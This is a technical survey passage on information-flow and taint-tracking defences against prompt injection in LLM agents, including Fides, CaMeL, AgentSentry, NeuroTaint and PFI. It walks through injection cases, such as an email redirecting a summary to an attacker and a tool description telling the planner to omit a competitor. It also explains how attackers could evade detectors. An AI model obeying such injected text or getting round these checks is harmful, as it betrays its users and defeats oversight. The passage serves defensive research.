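Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether a model could have given its answer without the less trusted inputs. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that says 8.4 million and an untrusted page that says around 8 million, and the model answers 8.4 million. Conservative labelling marks the answer as untrusted, although the trusted page was enough to produce it. Their method works as follows:

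1. The software runs the model on all the documents and gets an answer.
2. It looks for a less restrictive label. For each candidate, it sets aside every document that the label does not cover and computes how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the rest.
3. It chooses a label that passes this test and runs the model again on only the documents that the label covers.
4. It returns the new answer with the new label and discards the original answer.

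The test in step 2 uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For an answer y of n tokens,

perplexity(y | x, C) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where x is the prompt, C is the set of documents, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after the ones before it. If the model is certain of every token, the perplexity is 1. The software accepts a smaller set of documents C′ if

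perplexity(y | x, C′) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ

In their experiment with agents, Siddiqui and colleagues set the tolerance λ to 0.2. The software would drop the untrusted page if leaving it out raised the perplexity from 1.10 to 1.25, but would keep the page and its label if the perplexity rose to 1.60. One such comparison is enough when the only labels are trusted and untrusted, but with many unrelated labels, the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

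Step 3 justifies the narrower label because the model generates the new answer without receiving the excluded documents, so nothing in them can have shaped its wording. The comparison alone would not be enough, because it is only an estimate and an attacker might write a document that affects the answer while appearing not to. If the software wrongly excludes an important document, the new answer may be worse, but the label still covers everything the model read. Siddiqui and colleagues compare this approach to secure multi-execution, which runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level.

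The excluded documents can still influence which label the software chooses, because it examines the full context to choose one. With two labels, an attacker can affect whether the software returns a trusted answer, but not the content of a trusted answer. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text to prevent the software from finding a better label. If the labels protect secrets, the choice of label also leaks a little information, much as in Fenton's program, because a public label reveals that the secret documents made little difference to the answer.

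The method can also endorse information without anyone deciding to. Suppose an untrusted web page suggests a command and a university's IT administrator then confirms it in a trusted message. The trusted message is enough on its own to produce the answer, so the method labels the answer trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a useful feature. But a coworker who forwards a stranger's email with a warning also repeats the stranger's text. If the software gave the whole forwarded message the coworker's label, it would treat that text as trusted.

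For the experiment with agents, the researchers wrote 40 conversations and used two Llama 2 models. A better label was possible in 20 of the conversations. The method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one, and it excluded a document that the answer needed in at most two cases. Asking the models which documents they had used found only 9 of the better labels with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one. A harder test used 3,465 questions about news articles. A better label was possible for 647 of them, and with the smaller model the method found it for 57% of those. In 23% of the cases where it narrowed the label, it left out an article that the answer needed.

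In the email example, this method would not get the summary to the manager. The model's reply contains both the recipient and the body. Without the outsider's email, the model would be unlikely to write the same body, so the whole reply, including the recipient, would remain untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the search is unnecessary when the required label is known in advance, because the software can give the model only the documents that the label covers. An agent could therefore choose the recipient in one query without the emails and write the summary in another with them.

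### Screening the context before each step

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply a similar idea to the whole agent loop. The software divides the conversation into labelled regions, such as the subject and body of an email, and then takes these steps:

1. A screener selects the regions that the next step depends on, and the software joins their labels.
2. The software redacts every region that the joined label does not cover.
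3. The model reads the redacted conversation and requests a tool call, which gets the joined label.
4. If the policy forbids the call under that label, the software asks the user for approval.
5. The tool's result gets the join of its own label and the call's label.

The researchers built two screeners. One asks a language model which regions matter. The other runs a small open model over the conversation and a draft of the reply, and measures how much each region's tokens affect the reply through the model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text. A small neural network then classifies each region as relevant or not. It was right in 81% of test cases, so it would be a poor sole basis for a security decision.

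As in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, however, a mistake by the screener cannot give untrusted text a trusted label, because the model never sees the redacted text. If the screener selects too many regions, the user gets unnecessary approval requests, and if it selects too few, the model may lack information for the task. When the next step depends on one untrusted email, redaction leaves every other region with the same label visible, even if it is irrelevant. An injection in one of those regions can still mislead the model, and the policy check then has to stop the resulting call.

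On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack that violated the policy succeeded. One injection escaped tracking because it was in text that the researchers had labelled as the user's own. Without attacks, the system completed 10% fewer tasks with the language-model screener and 7.4% fewer with the attention screener. Completion rates were only 22% and 33% in the Slack environment, where tasks often require the agent to act on the contents of a web page. The experiment skipped forbidden calls, so the system would complete more tasks if a user could approve them. Screening also roughly doubled the cost and running time of the banking tasks.

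Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 further tasks to test for accidental leaks of private data. A system that asked for approval before every call did so unnecessarily in 30% of cases. The language-model screener reduced unnecessary requests to 8%, but in 11% of cases the system failed to ask when the task required private data. Because the software had redacted the data, such an error would spoil the task without leaking anything.

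### Reconstructing dependencies from a record of the run

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the context intact and estimates where each argument came from. The software turns the record of a run into a graph, with a node for each prompt, tool name, argument and result. A language model then adds connections missing from the record, such as a link between an argument and the email that supplied it, or between the choice of a tool and an earlier result that prompted it. The software looks up labels for the tools and data, passes them along the connections by the usual join rule, and checks the pending call before it runs.

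In the email example, an accurate graph would connect the recipient to the user's request and the body to the three emails. The recipient would be trusted and the body untrusted, a distinction that conservative labelling cannot make. But if the language model failed to infer a connection from the outsider's email to the recipient, the attacker's address would be labelled trusted and the agent would send the message. AgentArmor has no second run to correct the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that makes the model infer the wrong connections. They also say the system cannot handle instructions planted in a document that the user has asked the agent to follow.

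The evidence for AgentArmor's accuracy is weak because the paper reports inconsistent results. Its abstract and results table give a detection rate of 95.75% and a false-alarm rate of 3.66% on AgentDojo, but its discussion of the same experiment gives about 82% and more than 30%. The table also lists an overall attack success rate of 16.66% without the defence, but its figures for the four environments, weighted by AgentDojo's usual number of test cases, would give about 36%. According to the table, the defence sharply reduced task completion in two environments, from 79% to 41% in Banking and from 66% to 12% in Slack.

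### Replaying a decision with suspicious text removed

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, get their evidence by running the agent's next step again. After each tool result, the software saves the agent's state and generates the next action under up to four conditions without carrying it out. It can replace the user's request with a fixed probe, which asks whether the tool result is trying to direct the agent and, if so, what the agent would do. It can also delete the passages that the answer to the probe quotes as instructions. If the outsider's email contained an instruction and the agent obeyed it, the four replays might give these results:

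| | Original email | Email with the quoted passage deleted |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | send the summary to the attacker | send the summary to the manager |
| Fixed probe | send the summary to the attacker | no action |

Let a be the action that the agent proposes in response to the user's request, and let m be the action that the probe elicits. The software computes two scores, where p is the share of replays that produce exactly the given action:

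S_L = p(a | request, original email) − p(a | request, cleaned email)

S_M = p(m | probe, original email) − p(m | probe, cleaned email)

In the reported setup, each condition runs once, so p is either 0 or 1. Both scores are 1 in this example, and the software raises an alarm if both are above 0. It then continues from the cleaned email, so the manager still gets the summary. S_L would be unreliable on its own because the software compares complete arguments, so a slightly reworded summary would count as a different action. To catch instructions that take effect later, additional rules compare scores across three successive tool results and check for actions that an earlier probe elicited.

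Zhang and colleagues tested their defence with three models on an enlarged version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases, and no attacks succeeded. The defence intervened unnecessarily in 2.06% to 5.15% of ordinary runs, depending on the model, or two to five of the benchmark's 97 user tasks. *Causal Armor* (Kim, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test, which looks for an untrusted passage that supports an action when the user's request no longer decisively supports it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, 12.2% of attacks succeeded against that method, and it intervened in 57.7% of ordinary runs. Independent tests would be more convincing, since Zhang and colleagues were comparing the method with their own system.

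A replay is better evidence of cause than a model's opinion, because the agent makes the decision again. But AgentSentry deletes only the instructions the probe identifies, so if the probe finds none, the main rule cannot raise an alarm. The probe is designed not to treat ordinary procedures and factual claims as attempts at control. The fake installation guide from the introduction could therefore pass, since it contains only ordinary installation steps.

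A probe that flagged every procedure would also flag those the agent needs to follow. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* (2026) finds that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing text in the context, but fail in realistic settings where the agent needs that text.

### Four ways to match text

Cai and colleagues built an auditor called NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a completed run and reports which sources influenced which sinks. It first looks for content from the source in the arguments of a tool call. If it finds none, it then tests whether the source influenced the decision to make the call.

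The search for content has four stages, ordered from the most exact, which takes the least computation, to the most general. In the table, s is the source text, d is the argument, and e(s) and e(d) are their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning.

| Stage | Score | Condition for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted marker | 1 if the marker appears in d, otherwise 0 | score of 1 |
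| Longest common subsequence | length of LCS(s, d) ÷ length of the shorter text | at least 0.15 |
| Embedding similarity | e(s) · e(d) ÷ (‖e(s)‖ ‖e(d)‖) | at least 0.60 |
| Chunked similarity | highest embedding similarity between d and any chunk of s | above 0.60, with coverage of at least 0.10 |

For the first stage, NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the text that a source tool returns. If the code later appears in an argument, the agent must have copied it from that text. This method gives almost no false alarms, but the auditor must alter the tool's result before the agent reads it. It also fails if the agent copies an address without the code.

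The second stage looks for partial copying. A common subsequence consists of items that occur in both texts in the same order, possibly with other items between them. If a ten-word argument shares four words in the same order with a long web page, the score is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, well above the threshold. Cai and colleagues do not specify whether the items are words or characters. Comparing characters would make the test almost useless, because a long page contains most of the letters of any short argument in the right order. NeuroTaint's results suggest that it compares larger units or applies another condition.

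The third stage is meant to catch rewording. In one of the paper's examples, a source contains an instruction to forward all emails to an archive address before sending, and the agent later writes that best practice is to blind-copy the archiving service. The score is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. For text retrieved from memory, the threshold rises to 0.85.

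A single planted sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long web page. The fourth stage therefore splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each with the argument. This makes a planted sentence easier to find, but a match still shows only that two texts are similar. If an agent reads an article about a company's results and then writes about them from a trusted report, the article will also match.

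### Asking what the agent would have done

When none of the four stages finds a match, NeuroTaint replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found." It then gives a language model both versions of the agent's history and asks whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision. In the earlier example, the agent would have had no reason to contact the outside server without the poisoned search result.

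One passage in the paper says that NeuroTaint queries the agent again, but the prompt it describes is for a judge that predicts the agent's behaviour. The judge may be a different model from the agent, and it gives each prediction a confidence score that the paper acknowledges is not a calibrated probability. AgentSentry's replays can also vary by chance, but they sample the agent's own decisions. Where Cai and colleagues had token counts, the judge's queries averaged only 457 tokens, so the test provides little evidence of how well the judge would predict from the much longer histories of many real agents.

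Even a perfect prediction could miss an influence. Suppose two emails in the mailbox contain the same planted instruction. NeuroTaint removes one source at a time, so the remaining email would still lead the agent to make the call. The judge would correctly predict this both times, and NeuroTaint would report neither email. Cai and colleagues account for two sources that are both necessary for a decision, but here either email is sufficient, and an attacker can easily create this situation by sending the same email twice.

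### TaintBench

Existing benchmarks label actions as safe or unsafe but do not record whether a particular source influenced them. Cai and colleagues therefore created TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In the 200 positive scenarios, content from a source should reach a sink or influence the decision to use it. In the other 200, it should do neither. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and counted a scenario as detected if NeuroTaint flagged at least three of the runs.

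NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 positive scenarios, a recall of 93.5%, and raised 16 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 187 ÷ 203, or 92.1%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on Costa and colleagues' system, Fides.

| Type of scenario | Number | NeuroTaint's errors | Baseline's errors |
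|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive scenarios (errors are misses)** | | | |
| The agent copies the inserted marker | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| The agent copies other text, fully or in part | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| The agent rewords the text over several steps | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| The rewording is close to the detection threshold | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The text is one fragment of a longer source | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| The text passes between sessions or agents | 30 | 2 | 25 |
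| The source is trusted or has no label | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| The source influences only the decision | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| **Negative scenarios (errors are false alarms)** | | | |
| Source and argument share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| The model could have known the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A source and a sink both occur, without influence | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Other clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint's false alarms came mostly from scenarios in which the argument resembled the source without coming from it. It flagged all 14 of these, but only two of the other 186 negatives. Such errors are to be expected from a method that treats similarity as evidence of origin. Most of its misses occurred when repeated rewording lowered the similarity below the threshold.

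The comparison with the baseline gives little evidence of how Costa and colleagues' published planner would perform, because the planner would mark any call that followed an untrusted source in the same session. The baseline follows only known paths between tools. It missed 23 of the 40 scenarios in which a source influenced only the decision, and it flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have given a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's score, so conservative labelling would probably have beaten the baseline on F1, although with far more false alarms than NeuroTaint.

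NeuroTaint also had an advantage because the same team designed TaintBench. The benchmark's groups of positive scenarios correspond closely to NeuroTaint's own stages, with separate groups for inserted markers, copied strings, rewording, fragments and influence on decisions. The team did fix the scenario labels before comparing the detectors, and two of its members reviewed every scenario template. On two older benchmarks of unsafe actions, the detectors were almost equal. Both had an F1 of 0.760 on ToolEmu, and on the basic version of InjecAgent NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and the baseline 0.993. These benchmarks do not measure influence directly, so they cannot show whether NeuroTaint's large advantage extends beyond TaintBench.

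Cai and colleagues raise the embedding threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies", without explaining this setting. The paper also uses "control" for the negative scenarios. If the stricter threshold applied to those scenarios, the detector's settings included information about the right answer, and its false-alarm rate would be higher in real use.

NeuroTaint runs after the event, so it can help an investigator trace a leak but cannot stop the message from being sent. The analysis added an average of only 0.25 seconds per run unit, which suggests that running it before each call might be practical. False alarms would then interrupt the agent's work.

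### From a benchmark score to a list of alerts

Half of TaintBench's scenarios are positive, but in real use the share could be far smaller. Suppose that untrusted text improperly influences one in 1,000 calls to sensitive tools, and that NeuroTaint performs as it did on the benchmark, with a recall of 93.5% and a false-alarm rate of 16 ÷ 200, or 8%. In 100,000 calls, the outcome would be as follows:

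| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced by untrusted text | 100 | about 94 |
| Not influenced | 99,900 | 7,992 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 8,086 |

Only about 1.2% of the alerts would be real, or one in every 86 flagged calls, although the same detector had a precision of 92% on the benchmark.

The 8% figure may be too high for ordinary calls, because Cai and colleagues chose some of the negatives to be difficult. Without the 14 scenarios with a shared topic, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.1%, and about 8% of the alerts would be real. But an agent that researches a subject and writes about it will often produce text that resembles something it has read, so the difficult negatives might be typical for that agent.

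The assumption of one in 1,000 also depends on what counts as a real case. An agent that summarises emails uses untrusted text in almost every message it sends, as the user intended. NeuroTaint would flag these messages, correctly by its own definition. Most alerts would then be accurate but harmless, and attacks would be just as hard to find among them. The Android and browser trackers had the same problem.

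Cai and colleagues had a second language model decide which flagged calls were unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and upheld 179 of the 187 correct alerts. If it did as well in real use, the list of alerts would be much shorter. But they had told the model that the benchmark's test markers stood for sensitive content, a hint it would not have outside the benchmark. The model also read the untrusted text, so an attacker could try to influence its decisions.

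### When the attacker writes the text being measured

Base rates describe a detector's errors on cases that weren't chosen to evade it, but an attacker who knows how the detector works can look for cases it misses. The embedding model that NeuroTaint uses is public, so an attacker can try different wordings until the likely argument scores below 0.60. They can also repeat an instruction in two documents to defeat a test that removes one source at a time, or add a sentence that leads the judge to label the action as one the agent would have taken anyway.

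Tests against a fixed set of attacks cannot rule this out. None of AgentSentry's 949 attack cases succeeded, which would put the true success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence if they were a random sample of future attacks, but real attackers do not choose at random. Zhang and colleagues also ran a more demanding test with attacks that adapt to their defence, but it covers only the adaptations they tried.

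A more precise measure of influence would not fully solve the problem. *GIF* (2026) describes a method that slightly changes the numerical representation of each passage in the context and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. This score resembles the measure of control that Newsome and colleagues proposed for ordinary programs. But it describes the model's behaviour only near the text actually in the context. An attacker can write something quite different, and a passage with little influence in one wording may have a great deal in another.

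Methods that rerun the model on a reduced context are less exposed to this problem because their labels do not depend on an accurate estimate. An attacker who deceives Zhong and colleagues' screener can make it remove useful text or keep harmful text, but any harmful text it keeps will still have its label. The guarantee still requires correct labels at the sources and a policy that checks them. Rerunning the model also cannot make an answer trusted when the task depends on untrusted text. A model has to read the outsider's email to summarise it, so the summary will carry the email's label however many times the software regenerates it.

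## Passing untrusted text by reference so that its label survives

The basic planner cannot send the summary to the manager because one model both reads the emails and chooses the recipient. An agent can avoid this by using one model to read the emails and another to plan the tool calls. The planning model handles only the name of a variable that contains the emails, and ordinary code replaces the name with the text when it runs the tool. Because the code copies the text, much as a PHP interpreter copies a string, it can copy the label too.

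### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this division for assistants with access to private data. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer assumes that an attacker may control everything it writes. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between the models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

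1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name `$VAR2`, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply.

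The email can distort the summary, but it cannot add a tool call, because the privileged model never reads either. Willison allows an exception only when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called the design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

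Variables alone do not protect the arguments of a tool call. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in an email. The quarantined model extracts the address and stores it in a variable, which the privileged model passes as the recipient. Whoever wrote the email then decides where the report goes, even though the agent makes exactly the call the user requested. To detect this, the software needs a label on the variable.

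### The email example in Fides

Costa and colleagues combined variables with labels in Fides. When a tool returns a result, Fides compares the label of each part with the label of the planner's context. If adding a part would make the context's label more restrictive, Fides stores that part and its label in a variable and leaves the rest visible. The planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body. In the experiments, Fides hid data only for lack of integrity and relied on the policy checks for confidentiality.

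| Planner's request | What the software does |
|---|---|
| `read_emails(number=3)` | It stores the emails in `#read_emails_0` with an untrusted label. |
| `query_llm("Summarise", #read_emails_0)` | A quarantined model writes the summary. The software stores it in `#query_llm_0` with an untrusted label. |
| `send_message(manager, #query_llm_0)` | It replaces the variable with the summary and checks the call. The recipient is trusted and the body untrusted. |

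The summary's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of the variables that the quarantined model read. Conservative labelling still applies to that model, but the resulting label attaches only to the variable holding the summary. The planner's context stays trusted, so the recipient and the decision to send a message are trusted too. The call therefore satisfies the rule that the basic planner could not.

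If the outsider's email contains an instruction to write to another address, only the quarantined model reads that instruction. The manager may get a false or empty summary, but the outsider cannot change where it is sent.

### Answers with a limited number of values

Some requests require the planner to learn something from the text. In one example from Costa and colleagues, the user wants a calendar event if any of the latest three emails asks for a meeting. The planner can't determine this from a variable name, but it can query the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as true or false. The software enforces the type by allowing the model to generate only tokens that fit it. The planner could also inspect the variable itself, but that would copy the emails into its context and make the context untrusted. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract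 the details into another variable and passes that variable to `set_event`.

The answer is still untrusted, but an attacker can do little with it. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three, which is far too little for a new instruction or an email address. Fides adds the type to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted Boolean where it would reject an untrusted string.

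These limits add up over several questions. If the questions have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ possible answers, there are n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ possible combinations, which carry at most

log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ bits.

Twenty yes-or-no questions can therefore distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. A 20-character address made up of letters, digits, dots and at signs contains up to about 105 bits. A planner could get the whole address in 20 answers by asking for one character at a time, with only 38 options per answer. Fides's type labels would not show this, because joining two identical types gives the same type, so the type is still Boolean after a hundred Boolean answers. A policy that relied on the limit would also have to count the questions.

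The attacker does not write the questions, so this kind of leak would require an unusual plan. A single bit can do more damage if an important decision depends on it. If the planner's question is whether an invoice is genuine, and a "yes" leads it to pay, a false "yes" costs the user the full amount. The limit restricts how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how bad they are. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that Fides's evaluation did not use this exception, which Costa and colleagues had found unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks. Their results are therefore no evidence that the exception is safe.

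### Explicit secrecy and the integrity policy

Before a consequential call, Fides checks that the decision to make the call is trusted, along with any arguments its integrity policy names. If the planner has inspected no untrusted variable, the hidden text was not in its context and could not have changed its request. This guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, and it does not cover the content of arguments that the policy allows to be untrusted.

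The property that Costa and colleagues prove, explicit secrecy, concerns confidentiality. Let g be the function that describes how a particular sequence of steps changes the stored data. Two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, are low-equivalent, written d₁ =_L d₂, if they contain the same public values, whatever secrets they contain. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every sequence of steps it can take from d₁,

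d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

If the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets must not change the public data. Noninterference is stricter because it also covers how the secrets affect which steps the agent takes.

Suppose a user asks the agent to post "Friday's meeting is cancelled" on a public page if a private document mentions a takeover. Explicit secrecy allows the post because it contains no text from the document, but a reader who knows about the request can infer that the document mentions a takeover. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or network packet size. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

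*The LLMbda Calculus* likewise notes that Fides does not track secrets through such choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of how these choices affect security. It compares small two-model agents with reference versions that follow the same plan and differ only in the quarantined model's answers. Without labels, an agent leaks private notes when an injection makes the quarantined model quote them in a reply that the plan then sends. With labels and a monitor that checks them, the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does. But this guarantee fails if the plan branches on a labelled value. Each result applies to one specific plan.

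### Fides's results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o and policy checks, no injection achieved anything that the policy was meant to prevent. AgentDojo's code counted three successes in the Slack environment, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection. Without checks, 21 injections succeeded, compared with 152 against the basic planner. Those 21 were possible because the planner could still inspect a variable and follow instructions in it.

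The table compares the percentages of tasks completed when checks are on and there are no attacks. The last column gives the number of tasks whose sequence of steps depends on data the agent has not yet read.

| Environment | Basic planner | Fides | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0 | 59.0 | 2 of 40 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 41.0 | 2 of 20 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 52.5 | 7 of 16 |
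| Slack | 20.0 | 47.6 | 9 of 21 |

Fides was about 8 points better on average across the four environments, completing about 50 of the 97 tasks instead of 40. With o1 the advantage was 16 points. Fides did worse in the travel environment, where the policy hardly hindered the basic planner and GPT-4o often mishandled variables. With o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Some of GPT-4o's failures were unrelated to the policy. It confused variable names, and in one task it listed all the Slack channels although the user had already named the right one, which unnecessarily made its context untrusted. Some of its successes were also doubtful. One task asked the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner, which could see the amounts but not the descriptions, judged one payment suspicious by its size and changed the password.

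A simpler planner that could pass variables on but not read them completed about 44 tasks with checks. Costa and colleagues say that it completed some of these by guessing and that others counted as complete when the agent did nothing. Fides completed about six more tasks than this planner, but that difference may therefore understate the value of the quarantined model.

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, so these completion rates are a poor guide to current models. The security result should stay relevant for longer because the checks do not rely on the model's judgement. Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on Fides, is the closest thing to a later replication. It gives the planner information about the labels and policies and requires the planner to justify inspecting a variable before doing so. Without any human approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks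 than Fides. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent confirmation.

### CaMeL's plan as a program

Fides plans one step at a time. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program before any tool runs. For the email example, the program might be:

```
1  emails = read_emails(number=3)
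2  summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise", emails)
3  send_message(recipient=manager, body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. According to *SPA*, it records where each value came from and who may receive it, and enforces a policy for each tool. In this program, the interpreter would record that `summary` came from the emails and that the recipient came from the user's request.

A program's code again lies between the source and the sink, as in ordinary taint tracking. The interpreter can track values from line to line because it carries out the assignments itself. The only step it cannot trace is the quarantined model's work on line 2, but it can give the whole answer the input's label.

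The interpreter also checks arguments, so it would detect a recipient supplied by an outsider's email. The original two-model pattern had no such check, and in 2025 Willison added a note to the proposal saying that CaMeL addressed the pattern's flaws. But CaMeL still depends on the user's request, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy, and a wrong label at a source would cause errors in its checks, as it would in any tracker.

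Kolluri and colleagues report that such defences, including CaMeL and Fides, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The benchmark also suits advance planning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four branches. Almost 80% of the branches depended only on values within the plan, so few of them required a judgement about outside text.

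### Prompt Flow Integrity and the user's approval

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), a system by Kim and colleagues, lets the user decide about untrusted data more often. It has a trusted agent that plans and an untrusted agent that reads the untrusted data. Suppose the user wants the date and place of a conference emailed to someone. A web search returns an address and a page, which the software replaces with `#DATA0` and `#DATA1`. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to extract the two details from the page, receives them as `#DATA2` and `#DATA3`, and uses those names in its email.

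The untrusted agent can have its own tools, unlike Willison's quarantined model. It uses them with a separate access token, a credential that limits what they can do. By default the token permits nothing, but a developer can extend it to harmless operations such as a public web search. If an untrusted value would enter an operation that the untrusted agent could not perform itself, the software shows the user the value, its source and its destination, and asks for approval. Fides would send the summary of the three emails without asking, whereas PFI would normally show it to the user first because it contains the outsider's words.

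To follow untrusted text, such as the installation guide in the introduction, the trusted agent must explicitly request it as a prompt. The user sees the text and decides whether to trust it. If the user approves, the text enters the trusted agent's context as trusted data. This alerts the user to the fake guide, but a user who cannot tell that it is fake may still approve it.

Kim and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent both completed and kept safe from attack. On AgentDojo, which they modified to include data injections, an ordinary agent completed 81% of the tasks but only 12% safely. PFI completed 62% safely. No attack succeeded against PFI with any of the four models, but an attack counted as stopped if PFI raised an alert, so the result assumes that users reject every malicious request.

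PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. The evaluation reported no false alarms, but it counted an alert as correct whenever untrusted data entered a privileged operation, even if the data was harmless. PFI increased running time by 63% and token use by 91%. About three-quarters of its failures on tasks that the ordinary agent could do came from the trusted agent misusing data names or asking the untrusted agent badly framed questions. PFI also depends on trustworthy tools and on correct settings for which data and operations to trust. The researchers wrote these settings by hand for the experiments.

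### Planning without reading the tool descriptions

A planner normally reads a description of every tool, so a malicious tool can attack the planner before returning any data. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2026) demonstrated this on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. A user with two apps for calculating fares asked for a fare from each. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out its competitor, and the planner followed it.

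In ACE, the planner reads only the user's request and, if needed, a trusted note about the environment. It writes a program that calls hypothetical apps, such as `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer`. Another model then compares each hypothetical app with each plausible installed one, one pair at a time, so that no app can affect how the system judges another.

Because the whole program exists before anything runs, ACE can check it in advance, much as Denning's compiler did. It rejects a program that loads bank details and passes them to an email app with no clearance for financial data. When the program branches, ACE adds the condition's label to everything the program might assign under that condition. But Li and colleagues don't formally guarantee that the check is sound, because ACE's plans are in a restricted form of Python, which is hard to analyse completely.

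No injection made ACE run the attacker's app in the InjecAgent benchmark's 1,054 cases. On another benchmark, ACE ran the attacker's app in three of 2,000 trials, each time because the app suited the user's task. The expected app ran in 84% of InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o but in only 61% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the benchmark did not measure whether the results were correct. In a more demanding test of tool use, GPT-4o reached the right result in 80% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of task.

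### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final reply would solve it whatever the data is. Summarising three emails qualifies, because the plan can refer to the summary by a variable name. They classify 26 of AgentDojo's tasks as needing only variables, 51 as also needing a quarantined model to process text, and the other 20 as data-dependent.

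A request to complete everything on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. If each item matches one of a few foreseeable actions, the planner can give the quarantined model those actions to choose from. Otherwise, the planner has to read the list itself. In Fides, reading the list makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks every later call that requires a trusted decision.

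Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse the list instead. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten such items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. Endorsing the email takes one approval, instead of the ten needed if Prudentia reads it without endorsement. But that approval covers everything in the email, including an instruction the user may have overlooked, while ten separate requests would each show a specific action. Prudentia can also read the text without endorsement if it predicts that it will make no consequential calls afterwards. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than Fides on AgentDojo, and none on a benchmark for web agents that contains only data-independent tasks.

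*APPA* (2026) describes an agent that tries to recover when a check blocks a call. The software searches the changes that the policy permits for a way to continue. This can save a task that would otherwise fail because its steps are in a poor order, but it cannot make an untrusted to-do list a trusted source of instructions.

### Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent works through screenshots, clicks and typing, so most of its actions depend on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write branches for the situations it predicts. The program has a quarantined model describe the screen, checks a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches.

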